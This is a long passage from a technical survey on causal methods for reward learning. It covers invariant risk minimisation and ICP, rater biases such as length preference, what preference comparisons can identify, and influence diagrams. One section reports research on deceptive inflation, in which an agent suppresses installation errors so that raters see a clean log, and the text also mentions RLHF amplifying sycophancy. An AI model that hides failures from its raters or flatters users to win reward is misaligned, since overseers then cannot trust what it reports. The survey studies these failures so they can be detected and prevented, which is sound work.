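$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[\mathcal{L}_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\mathcal{L}_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The penalty is zero when scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment.

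IRM is more lenient than ICP in one respect, because under the usual losses it requires only the target's *average*, given the representation, to be the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with a cause, a target and an effect, in which the noise in the target has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression on both features puts weights of 0.09 on the cause and 0.91 on the effect in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. A regression on the cause alone has a slope of 1 in both. IRM can therefore select the cause, while ICP rejects every subset, including the correct one, because the noise variance changed. Raters who are equally fair in both environments but more careless in one would create the same situation.

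IRM gives less protection than ICP in another respect. ICP takes the intersection of the invariant feature sets, but IRM looks for the most accurate invariant predictor, which may use effects. For example, the earlier predictor $0.2\,C + 0.8\,D$ combines correctness with a later reading of the reward. Its weights don't depend on the variance of $C$, so it is invariant across environments that differ only in $C$. IRM would choose it over correctness alone because it is more accurate. ICP would return correctness alone as long as the variance of $C$ differed between environments.

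*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar medical example. A symptom of skin cancer is related to the disease in the same way in two groups of patients, and using that symptom improves the diagnosis. To rule out $D$ as an input to a reward model, the developers would need an environment in which the counter had already malfunctioned or someone had already edited it.

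### Proved limits of IRM

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model in which each input combines invariant features with $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to the label varies across environments. When the input is a linear mixture of these features, and apart from degenerate cases, the best IRM solution uses only the invariant features if and only if there are more than $d_e$ training environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, some solution that uses environmental features satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower loss than the best predictor that uses only invariant features.

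For example, suppose correct answers exceed wrong ones by 1 unit of length and 3 units of formatting in one environment, and by 3 units of length and 1 of formatting in another, with the same independent noise throughout. Neither feature alone has a stable relation to correctness, but their sum differs by 4 units in both environments, so a representation that adds them satisfies the constraint exactly. ICP would reject the pair because it fits a separate slope to each feature, and those slopes change between environments. In a third environment where each feature differs by 1 unit, the sum differs by only 2, and no other weighted combination is stable across all three. Each environment removes one degree of freedom, but text may have far more spurious properties than developers have environments.

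When the input is a non-linear mixture of features, the number of training environments no longer provides a guarantee. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal one on almost all the training data but uses every available feature elsewhere. When there are many environmental features, its invariance penalty is so small that distinguishing it from the ideal predictor would take an exponentially large sample. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, it behaves like a predictor trained the ordinary way, and if the environmental features reverse their relation to the label there, it gets nearly everything wrong. This matters for reward models because optimising a policy can push its answers outside the range of the training data.

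*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates a further flaw in the practical version of IRM, using two yes-or-no features. One agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. The other agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in a second, and only 10% in a new one. The losses below assume unlimited data. A predictor that always outputs zero would have a loss of 0.5.

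| | First training environment | Second training environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM as defined | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear predictor | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRM as defined ignores the unstable feature. The linear version, which IRMv1 approximates, relies on it more heavily than ordinary training does. Its constraint checks only whether multiplying all the outputs by one factor would improve them. A predictor can pass this check by being overconfident when the two features agree and underconfident when they disagree, so that the errors cancel. Kamath and colleagues prove that this failure can persist even with infinitely many training environments. They also point out that finite samples worsen the problem, because even the right features have a slightly different best predictor in each sample.

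### The cost of searching

ICP avoids these loopholes by testing explicit subsets, but $p$ features have $2^p$ subsets, which is about a million for twenty features and a billion for thirty. ICP can stop early when the empty set passes, or when the subsets accepted so far share no feature. Otherwise it has to test every subset, so the search takes longest when ICP ends up selecting features.

Peters and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. An analyst who assumes that the target has at most $s$ direct causes need only test subsets up to that size. The analyst can also screen the features first with an ordinary predictive method and run ICP on those that remain. If the screen keeps all the direct causes with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the overall guarantee weakens only to $1-2\alpha$. A Markov boundary search could do this screening, since the boundary contains the direct causes, but it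 would reintroduce the faithfulness assumption.

Probably no algorithm can find invariant features quickly in every case. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even deciding whether any exist is NP-hard. This holds for a linear model with only two environments and all variances and covariances known exactly, where the task is to decide whether some non-empty subset of features has the same non-zero slopes in both environments. An algorithm guaranteed to do this in polynomial time could also be used to solve a huge class of other problems in polynomial time, which nobody expects to be possible.

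The proof translates a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a search for an invariant subset. The puzzle has $k$ clauses, each containing three true-or-false conditions, and a solution is an assignment of truth values that makes at least one condition in every clause true. Seven of the eight possible combinations of values for three conditions satisfy a clause. The translation creates one feature for each of these combinations in each clause, plus one extra feature, for $7k+1$ in all. In the first environment, no two features are correlated. In the second, the covariances make the slopes shift whenever a subset includes two contradictory combinations, and the extra feature forces any invariant subset to include exactly one combination per clause. Each invariant subset therefore corresponds to one solution of the puzzle.

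The problem stays hard even when only one subset is invariant, so the difficulty doesn't come from having many candidates. It also stays hard if approximately correct slopes are enough. Finding a small predictive set is easier in this respect, because fast methods such as the lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients, still predict reasonably well. Grow-Shrink, by contrast, needs relatively few tests because faithfulness lets it build the boundary one variable at a time.

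These results describe the worst case, and extra structure can make the problem easy. If the direct causes are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, and every subset containing a misleading feature has unstable slopes, Gu and colleagues show that it is enough to check the features one at a time and discard any whose own slope changes. In the numerical example, correctness has a slope of 1 twice and stays, while length goes. They build a regularised regression on this idea, which minimises

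$$\text{average squared error} + \gamma \sum_j w_j\,|\beta_j|.$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$, and $w_j$ measures how much the predictions made with that feature vary between environments. Stable features are not penalized. With $\gamma = 0$ the method is ordinary regression on the pooled data, and as $\gamma$ grows its solution moves smoothly towards the invariant one. A second setting controls how many features the method examines together when it computes $w_j$. Examining more takes more computation but allows weaker assumptions.

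The intermediate values of $\gamma$ are useful because strict invariance discards useful information. In Gu and colleagues' cow example, 95% of the cows stand on grass in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant classifier ignores the grass, though grass would help in any new environment where more than half the cows stand on it. Kostin and colleagues give this loss as one reason ordinary training often beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks. The other is that the available environments often aren't enough to identify the invariant features. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) adds that the conditions that would guarantee success in new environments, such as training data that cover every combination of causal and spurious factors, can't be verified with only a few environments.

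Associations such as cows appearing on grass usually still hold in a benchmark's new environment, but optimising a policy can break them. This strengthens the case for giving up some accuracy in a reward model to rely on invariant features, although it doesn't make those features easier to identify.

A few labels from the new environment can help in choosing among candidate subsets. Kostin and colleagues study an analyst who has several candidates, plenty of old data and a small labelled sample from the new environment. To pick the best candidate, the analyst needs a sample size roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by the gap in error between the best one and the rest. If the gap is too small for the sample to detect, no algorithm can reliably exploit the candidates. Developers could collect such a sample by having raters judge a few hundred of the trained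 policy's own answers.

### Where environments for reward learning could come from

Developers usually pool and shuffle their comparisons before training. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling discards the evidence about which relations are stable. Splitting the shuffled dataset at random doesn't recover that evidence, because the halves differ only by chance. Developers therefore have to record where each comparison came from.

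They can also split existing data into environments. Peters and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds when the data is split on any measured variable that is neither the target nor one of its effects. If the target is approval, the data can be split by a question's topic, but not by whether an answer was later reused as a model answer, because approval influences reuse.

Prompts are the easiest source of environments. In the invented approval data from earlier, well-documented topics and other topics can serve as two environments. Raters approve 86% of answers in the first and 63% in the second, so the empty set fails the invariance test. Correctness alone fails because raters approve 54% of wrong answers in the first and 36% in the second. Length alone also fails because they approve 87% of long answers in the first and 75% in the second. Correctness and length together pass, so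 ICP returns both, as Grow-Shrink did.

Prompts are not suitable environments when raters want different things from different tasks. For example, raters may value brevity more in summaries than in stories. The type of task then changes the mechanism that produces the label, so developers should include it as a feature instead of treating it as an environment.

**Response generators** give the most control. Developers can collect answers from several models, or instruct one model to write at different lengths, while the same raters judge everything. This changes the features but not the raters, as ICP requires, provided the raters can't tell and don't care which model wrote an answer. Successive versions of the policy are also generators, and they show where optimisation is heading. It is hard to change one property at a time because a model told to write more briefly may also drop caveats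 or make more mistakes.

Splitting data by **time** gives useful variation, because users ask about new subjects and models improve. But companies also revise their instructions to raters, and raters get used to a certain style of answer. A split at the date of a new guideline would compare two different labelling mechanisms. Splitting the data within a period between revisions is safer, though it may offer less variety.

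Rater pools are the riskiest source of environments when the target is the recorded label. If two pools judge alike but receive different prompts, splitting by pool works as well as splitting by prompt. But if one pool favors length more than the other, the mechanism that produces the label differs between environments. With enough data, the test will then reject even the subset that contains all the label's causes, and the guarantee no longer applies.

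## Whether labels reveal the intended causes

Testing for invariance across environments can find the causes of a target. In reward learning, however, the target is usually a recorded label, and its causes may include features the designers don't want to reward.

### Raters who like long answers

In the earlier two-environment example, experts measured the reward itself. It depended only on correctness $C$, and ICP returned correctness. Suppose the developers replace that measurement with scores from raters who also like length $L$:

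$$\text{label} = C + 0.5\,L + \text{noise}.$$

Nothing else changes. Better answers are still longer in environment 1 and shorter in environment 2, where correctness also varies more.

| Subset | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Label has variance 3.5 | Label has variance 2.25 | Fails |
| $L$ | Slope 1 | Slope −0.3 | Fails |
| $C$ | Slope 1.5 | Slope 0.5 | Fails |
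| $C$ and $L$ | Slopes 1 and 0.5, error variance 1 | Slopes 1 and 0.5, error variance 1 | Passes |

ICP now returns $\{C, L\}$. Length is correctly included as a cause of the label, because lengthening an answer raises its score. But it is not an intended cause, and more data would only strengthen the result. The output doesn't indicate that either feature is unwanted, since both are causes of the label.

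Varying the raters doesn't necessarily help ICP. Suppose the pool in environment 2 ignores length, so its label is $C$ plus noise. Every subset then fails ICP's invariance test, including the full one, whose slopes on correctness and length are 1 and 0.5 in the first environment and 1 and 0 in the second. ICP selects nothing, but the two regressions still show that the pools agree about correctness and disagree about length.

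The regressions don't show which pool is right. If the weights on length had been 0.7 and 0.5, the analyst would have found a difference of 0.2, but nothing in the data would have suggested that the remaining 0.5 was also a bias. If both pools had used 0.5, the analyst would have found no difference.

### A bias that every rater shares

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a general version of this for pairwise choices. They give each rater $k$ a bias $\theta_k$ towards answers with some declared attribute, such as Markdown formatting. Let $\delta$ be 1 for answers with the attribute and 0 for the others. The rater then compares answers by a perceived reward $r + \theta_k\,\delta$, and for any number $c$,

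$$r + \theta_k\,\delta \;=\; (r + c\,\delta) + (\theta_k - c)\,\delta.$$

So if the attribute's true value is $c$ higher and every rater's bias is $c$ lower, all the choice probabilities stay the same. If enough raters judged the same comparisons to link the whole pool, the votes determine the differences between raters' biases but not the average bias.

That missing number has a large effect on the trained policy. With a bias of 0.5, a rater choosing between two equally good answers picks the one with the attribute 62% of the time. If training treats this preference as real reward, with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy's odds of giving an answer with the attribute rather than the same answer without it increase by a factor of $e^{0.5/0.1}$, or about 148.

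BA-DPO adds the bias terms to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers then choose the undetermined number themselves, either by keeping the original model's rate of the attribute or by setting a target rate. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice "a normative decision". In one test, they simulated 60 annotators who favoured answers signed with names that suggested a particular gender and race. Ordinary DPO moved the policy from an even balance to using a favoured kind of name with probability 0.96, and BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that shift. In another test, with judgements from 227 real annotators, BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added. The correct result is known in the first test because the researchers planted the bias, but nobody knows how much of the extra length in the second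 was unwanted.

Raters may also share a preference for answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that if a program checks answers for correctness and the reward still favours agreement, the reward is misspecified. When the reward comes from raters' preferences, favouring agreement accurately reflects what they chose.

A user's bias can also affect their choices in exactly the same way as a fact about the world. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options with different probabilities of success and sometimes mistakes a failure for a success. If an option succeeds half the time and the user misreads 40% of its failures, it appears to succeed 70% of the time. An unbiased user whose option actually succeeds 70% of the time behaves identically, so an observer who sees only the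 choices cannot tell the two users apart.

Experiments can expose some biases of this kind. For example, an observer can test whether users discount bad news about options they already trust by making a trusted option fail repeatedly. A biased user will keep choosing the option when an unbiased one would abandon it. But the test can fail when the bias doesn't depend on what the user believes. For instance, a user who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure will react to forced failures as an unbiased user does.

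### What comparisons can identify

If raters see everything that happened and choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, unlimited data on their comparisons determines the difference in value between any two courses of events, and therefore which policy is best by the raters' own standard. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates this known result.

Real datasets cover few of the possible texts, so developers need to extrapolate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give conditions under which comparisons identify how raters would choose between answers they were never shown.

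- **Consistency:** the recorded label is the choice that this rater makes when given this prompt and these two answers.
- **No confounding:** nothing unrecorded affects both which texts a rater sees and which ones the rater prefers.
- **Latent sufficiency:** a limited set of underlying features captures everything in the text that affects the rater's reward.
- **Latent positivity:** every combination of those features occurs in the data.

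Confounding is likely when users write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other users do. A reward model trained on everyone's choices may then learn that jargon suits niche topics, when in fact it suits experts.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested weak positivity on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers for truthfulness and instruction-following, among other qualities. They generated labels from a known reward, weighted one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two were correlated in training. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the correlation was negative, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in the full dataset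 is 0.63. No combination of features was strictly missing, so the problem was too few informative examples, which more data could in principle have solved.

A second experiment simulated confounding with Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which raters judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and a rather different set for harmlessness. When the training data paired each objective only with its own kind of prompt, all three reward models scored below 55% on the opposite pairings, such as judging the helpfulness of answers to prompts written to elicit harm. Mixing prompts and objectives in training improved all three. They also improved when the network's description of the text was separated from the part that applies the objective and was discouraged from encoding the type of prompt. However, the models were told which objective each rater had, which real datasets seldom record.

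All of this concerns the label, so if the four conditions held perfectly for the raters who like long answers, developers would learn that length has a weight of exactly 0.5 in those raters' choices.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines spurious features by their relation to the true reward instead. Under the observational definition, a feature is spurious if the average true reward doesn't vary with it, given the prompt and the other features. Under the causal definition, a feature is spurious if the causal graph has no arrow from it to the true reward. The two definitions agree if the features vary freely enough, faithfulness holds, and no unmeasured common cause links the features and the reward.

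The two definitions can easily give different results. Suppose an assistant writes more when it knows the answer, and nobody has recorded whether it knew. Length then predicts correctness even among answers to the same prompt, so it counts as relevant under the first definition and spurious under the second. Applying either definition also requires data on the true reward, which a set of comparisons doesn't contain.

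### Features that all raters use

If raters have different quirks, the features that they all respond to might be the intended ones. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that such shared features can be recovered from data. In their model, a text has $n$ underlying variables, and each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some of them plus noise. If one rater uses variables 1 to 4 and another uses 3 to 5, the shared variables are 3 and 4. The theorem guarantees that a suitably sparse representation will contain the information in variables 3 and 4 and nothing from the others, although it may mix the two.

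The theorem's conditions are demanding. The texts must vary in all $n$ directions, and so must the raters' weights, which in practice requires at least as many raters as variables. The weights must not follow a pattern that makes some combination of features cancel out for every rater. The theorem also treats each rater's reward as a number, but a comparison records only the rater's choice.

Even then, the shared features are the intended ones only if two further assumptions hold, which Ng and colleagues state. Every rater must use all the intended features, and no spurious feature may be common to all raters. They acknowledge that a spurious factor used by every rater would be indistinguishable from a true cause. Length is an obvious candidate. The method can also exclude an intended feature. For example, if one rater in a hundred never checks facts, accuracy drops out of the shared set.

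Their experiments test a different theorem, in which developers name and measure a spurious feature. The method looks for the largest set of underlying variables that is statistically independent of that feature. By naming the feature, developers supply information about their intent that the labels lack, but requiring independence can remove too much. In the invented approval data from earlier, long answers were correct more often than short ones, so a method that removed everything related to length would discard correctness too.

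### Raters who disagree or change

When raters want different things, even the meaning of the pooled votes becomes unclear. Consider two invented populations choosing between answers A and B.

| | Who prefers what | Votes for A | Average preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | Everyone prefers A by 0.48 points | 62% | A, by 0.48 |
| Population 2 | 70% prefer A by 2 points, 30% prefer B by 6 points | 62% | B, by 0.4 |

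With one vote per person, the two populations produce the same data, although their average preferences are opposite. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm can learn the ranking by average reward from such data without information about who gave each vote, even when there are only two answers and two types of user.

Asking the same person the same question repeatedly would distinguish the two populations, because each person in the first picks A about 62% of the time, while people in the second are far more consistent. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repetitions this takes and notes that they are hard to get. One large collection from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Asking people to rank several answers can also help.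 According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers rather than comparisons of two.

We can know that raters disagree without knowing why. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks when data can be used to distinguish lasting differences between people from ties that raters had to break because the form had no option for a tie. Raters may also disagree because their attention is limited. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that comparisons generally aren't enough to separate what raters value from what they notice and what they pick by default. A near-even vote may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains an error most raters missed. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models, Xing also found more cycles (A beats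 B, B beats C and C beats A) than chance would produce, and giving each answer a single score can't reproduce a cycle.

The same rater may also judge differently from one month to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress, for example from labelling distressing material, could change what raters reward. They suspect it might lead raters to favour answers that offer quick, strong emotional validation. Independent changes centred on the rater's normal judgement would average out over many labels, but a lasting shift in one direction would not, especially if all raters worked under the same conditions. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not yet measured any effect.

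Splitting the data by time could reveal a shift that began partway through, but if the raters were under the same strain throughout, every period would look alike.

### Qualities that raters cannot see

Length affects the label even though designers don't want it to, and a difference they care about may have no effect. Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs software while a rater reads only the log. If the agent adds a command that hides error messages, a failed installation leaves the same log as one it never attempted. The label can't depend on which happened, so even a method that identified the label's causes perfectly would ignore the difference.

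Lang and colleagues name two kinds of behaviour that can result. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better because raters overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best policy. In *overjustification*, the policy gives raters a more accurate impression at the expense of the task, for instance by printing long, unwanted logs to prove that an installation succeeded. They prove that if the policy that looks best to raters is not truly optimal, it must show at least one of these behaviours compared with a truly optimal policy that raters would not rank best. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

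Even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the rater's beliefs, labels reveal only the average value of cases the rater can't tell apart. If the log shows a successful installation, for example, the rater can't tell whether the agent had also switched on the command that hides errors. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases equally likely and values the result at 5. Each case could be worth 5, but the honest installation could also be worth 0 and the one with errors hidden 10, or −100 and 110. Both of these alternatives would favour hiding errors.

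In other situations the beliefs do contain enough information. The true values are ambiguous only to the extent that they could change without changing the rater's expected value for any possible observation, apart from a constant added to everything. In the example with long logs, no such change exists. Lang and colleagues tested four small simulated cases in which ordinary training failed to find the best policy. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck.

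Someone still has to find out what raters believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* shows that a broader model that includes the true belief model as a special case can be enough, if it still leaves no ambiguity. The paper proposes building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which assumes that those representations contain the concepts raters use.

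John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why that assumption matters. People care about things in their model of the world, such as whether a stranger is happy, and not about the pictures or text in front of them. In the essay's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low when its news reports show mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI could conclude that people mainly want mass killings to stay out of the news.

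More careful questioning wouldn't fully solve this. People care about some things that none of their choices affect, so their behaviour can't show how much they care. They may also value things that don't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts, and then no variable in the world corresponds to the one in their heads. Wentworth expects many ordinary concepts to correspond to something in the world. "Tree", for example, describes a pattern that any good model of the Earth would include.

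Causal feature selection assumes that each variable already measures what it is supposed to measure. A column called "correctness" contains whatever a grader or a program wrote there. A capable language model may understand well what people mean by a correct answer, but training still has to reward correctness rather than a grader's impression of it.

### Partly legitimate features and trusted labels

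Length can also contribute to quality as well as imitate it, since thorough answers tend to be longer, as Lamparth and colleagues note. Treating it as simply spurious is therefore too crude. Suppose length is the sum of useful detail and padding, and raters add 0.5 points for each unit of length. The raters then reward detail and padding equally. Designers who want to reward only detail can't do so by either keeping or dropping length as a feature. Lamparth and colleagues say that separating the parts of a single feature takes further assumptions or evidence, such as interventions or trusted "gold" labels.

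Labels can show where a cruder correction reduces a reward model's agreement with raters, but not whether that agreement was worth keeping. In the test data used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), raters chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs. After a correction for length, the reward model agreed with raters less often on those pairs and more often on the rest. Zhao and colleagues argue that the lost agreement was a shortcut, since ranking by length alone would get every one of those pairs right. Some of it may have been, but raters could also have chosen longer answers for their detail, and the labels would be the same in either case.

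Experiments can separate raters' preference for complete answers from their preference for long ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that few answers are both complete and succinct, so developers would have to write some, along with padded versions that add no content. Raters' choices between the two versions would show how much they like padding for its own sake. If they do like it, designers who don't want padding rewarded must overrule the raters.

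One way to do so is to state a norm, such as that extra length should not increase the reward unless it adds relevant content. Another is to collect a small set of trusted labels. In the example at the start of this section, suppose experts measure the true reward of 100 answers from environment 1. Subtracting the experts' score from the raters' label leaves $0.5\,L$ plus noise. If the two sources of noise are independent, regressing this difference on length estimates the coefficient of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.1. A small set of trusted labels can therefore reveal a shared bias that collecting more ordinary labels would not.

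Different ambiguities need different extra labels. For hidden errors, the trusted raters must see what the others couldn't, such as the full state of the machine. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers reward models that predict both an average reward for each answer and how much that reward varies. Comparisons alone can't identify the scale of either, but adding judgments of single answers against two fixed thresholds can.

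Trusted labels work only if the experts are free of the bias in question, and in some fields it isn't clear whom to trust. Lamparth and colleagues describe a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical answers using the same written criteria. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. Interviews showed that the differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks, so more careful rating would not have removed them. Developers would have to choose a framework before they could treat any of those ratings as the true reward.

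## Which observations an optimal policy needs

Given an objective and a causal graph, we can determine which observations an optimal policy might need. Someone has to supply the objective, because labels don't establish which one designers should want.

### Requisite observations

An *influence diagram* is a causal graph with two special kinds of node. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, and a utility node stands for something the agent tries to increase. An arrow from a variable into the decision node means that the agent observes the variable before choosing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out what a system trained on a given objective would respond to.

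An observation is *material* if removing it lowers the best expected utility the agent can achieve. Checking this takes all the probabilities and payoffs, but the graph alone can rule some observations out. Let $D$ be the decision, $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ the agent's observations, and $U^D$ the utilities downstream of the decision. An observation $X$ is *nonrequisite* if the following d-separation holds, and *requisite* otherwise:

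$$X \perp U^D \mid \{D\} \cup \mathrm{Pa}^D \setminus \{X\}.$$

Once we know the decision and all the other observations, no open path connects $X$ to any utility that the decision can affect.

Take a self-driving car that must either brake or drive on. It observes a traffic light, its own speed, a billboard, and a dashboard indicator that shows whether the brake was on a moment ago. The indicator comes from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Leaving out the arrows from the four observations into the decision, the graph is:

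```
earlier light → traffic light → outcome
earlier light → earlier braking → speed → outcome
earlier braking → brake indicator
decision → outcome
billboard
```

The traffic light and the speed are both requisite because each has an arrow directly into the outcome, which nothing else can block. The indicator has two routes to the outcome that avoid the decision. One goes back to the earlier braking and then through the speed, and knowing the speed blocks it. The other goes back to the earlier light and then through the current light, and knowing the current light blocks it. The indicator is therefore nonrequisite. The billboard is also nonrequisite, because it has no route to the outcome that avoids the decision.

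Whether the indicator is requisite depends on what else the car observes. If the speedometer fails, the route through speed opens and the indicator becomes requisite, even though it is an effect of braking. A car that has just braked is probably moving more slowly, so the indicator gives information about speed.

A simple example that ignores speed shows how much the observations are worth. The rewards are invented: 1 for driving through a green light, −4 for driving through a red one, and 0 for stopping. Half the lights are red. A human has been driving until now, and the light is red 90% of the time when the indicator is on and 10% of the time when it is off.

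| What the car observes | Best policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Light and indicator | Drive on green | 0.5 |
| Light only | Drive on green | 0.5 |
| Indicator only | Drive when it is off | 0.25 |
| Neither | Always stop | 0 |

The third row holds only for the car's first decision. After that, the car controls the brake, so the indicator just shows its last action. A car that drove on will keep driving, at an average of −1.5 per decision, and a car that stopped will never start again. De Haan and colleagues describe this failure in policies trained to imitate an expert, which can learn to brake only when the indicator is already on. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still calls it "a standing hazard of imitation learning".

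For a single decision, Everitt and colleagues prove that no graphical test can do better than checking whether an observation is requisite. Nonrequisite observations are never material, and every requisite observation is material for some choice of probabilities and payoffs on the same graph, though not necessarily for all. For example, if driving through a red light had a payoff of 0.1 instead of -4, the best policy would drive on either colour, so the light would be immaterial despite being requisite.

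When there are several decisions, *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives a matching result for diagrams in which the agent remembers the important past observations. For other diagrams, *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) proves that some conditions of a proposed test are necessary, but leaves open whether the others are.

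An optimal policy can also respond to a variable it doesn't observe. In a hypothetical example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education and therefore the grade, and gender affects neither. Gender is therefore nonrequisite, but the school is requisite, so an optimal predictor may respond to race through it. The university doesn't want applicants treated differently by race, but its objective rewards only accuracy. Removing the school from the inputs would stop the predictor from responding to race but might make it less accurate, and the university can't determine from the diagram whether to accept that loss.

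### Three meanings of "causal"

Papers on reinforcement learning may call a feature causal because the agent's actions affect it, because it affects the reward, or because the best decision requires it. These criteria can select different features. In the driving example, the car might also observe the outside temperature and the shadow of a pedestrian who has just stepped behind a parked van. The temperature affects the passengers' comfort, which is part of the reward but doesn't depend on whether the car brakes.

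| Observation | Car's actions affect it | It affects the reward | Requisite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic light | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brake indicator | Yes | No | No |
| Outside temperature | No | Yes | No |
| Pedestrian's shadow | No | No | Yes |
| Billboard | No | No | No |

The middle column ignores effects that pass through the car's own decision, since otherwise anything the policy used would count.

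The shadow is requisite because it reveals a pedestrian the car can't see. It doesn't cause collisions, so selecting only causes of the reward would discard it. The policy can safely ignore the temperature, even though it is a cause of the reward, because it affects only a utility that the decision doesn't affect.

Selecting observations by controllability can discard ones that an optimal policy needs. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) defines an agent's "sphere of influence" as the observations whose later distribution changes when someone sets one of the agent's actions. The method has the agent act at random, compares the results with a baseline, and hides every observation that doesn't respond. Acting at random removes any confounding between the agent's usual actions and irrelevant readings. But in the driving example, the method would keep the brake indicator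 and hide the traffic light. The paper's experiments don't test such a case, because the added distractors never affect the reward.

*CF-JEPA* (2026) also uses only the controllable part of the state for control, and acknowledges that this part can't capture things that directly interfere with the task. According to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), a 2022 method called Denoised MDP counts information as useful only if it is both controllable and related to the reward. Taken literally, that rule would also exclude the traffic light, because the agent can't control it.

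*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the world that sorts information into four groups, by whether the agent can control it and whether it helps predict the reward. A traffic light would be uncontrollable but relevant, and a policy could still use it.

### Finding the causes of the return

Researchers can use invariance across environments to find the features that affect the reward when they don't have a causal graph. The usual model of a sequential task is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. In a *Block MDP* the state is hidden, but each observation could have come from only one state. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) studies families of environments with the same hidden states, dynamics and rewards but different observations, as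 when the lighting changes around a robot.

Let $S$ contain the variables that directly determine the reward, together with everything that affects those variables over time. Zhang and colleagues prove that if two observations agree on $S$, then any action leads to the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the next values of $S$ under both. This holds in every environment in the family, so a policy can ignore variables outside $S$ without losing expected reward. The main step of the proof is that $S$ contains the causes of each of its members, so nothing outside $S$ can affect how it evolves.

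$S$ includes indirect causes because the agent maximises its *return*, the total reward over time. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward. Predicting the return also requires their velocities, which determine where the cart and pole will be next.

To find $S$ in data, Zhang and colleagues run ICP with the reward as the target, then run it again with each selected variable as the target, until no new variables appear. With $n$ variables, each run uses an error rate of $\alpha/n$. The method handles only linear relationships and, like ICP, is slow when there are many variables.

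The theorem also requires that variables not affect one another within a single time step and that each environment be an intervention on one observed variable. That variable must lie outside $S$, because otherwise the environments would have different dynamics.

This last condition conflicts with ICP's need for environments that change the reward through its causes. If no environment intervenes on $S$, and the starting states and the policy that collects the data are also the same, the reward has the same distribution everywhere and ICP returns no variables. Zhang and colleagues note that when environments intervene on $S$, ICP still finds the right variables, but the guarantee no longer covers all the environments together. Collecting data from different starting states could avoid this conflict, since it changes how often each state occurs without changing the dynamics.

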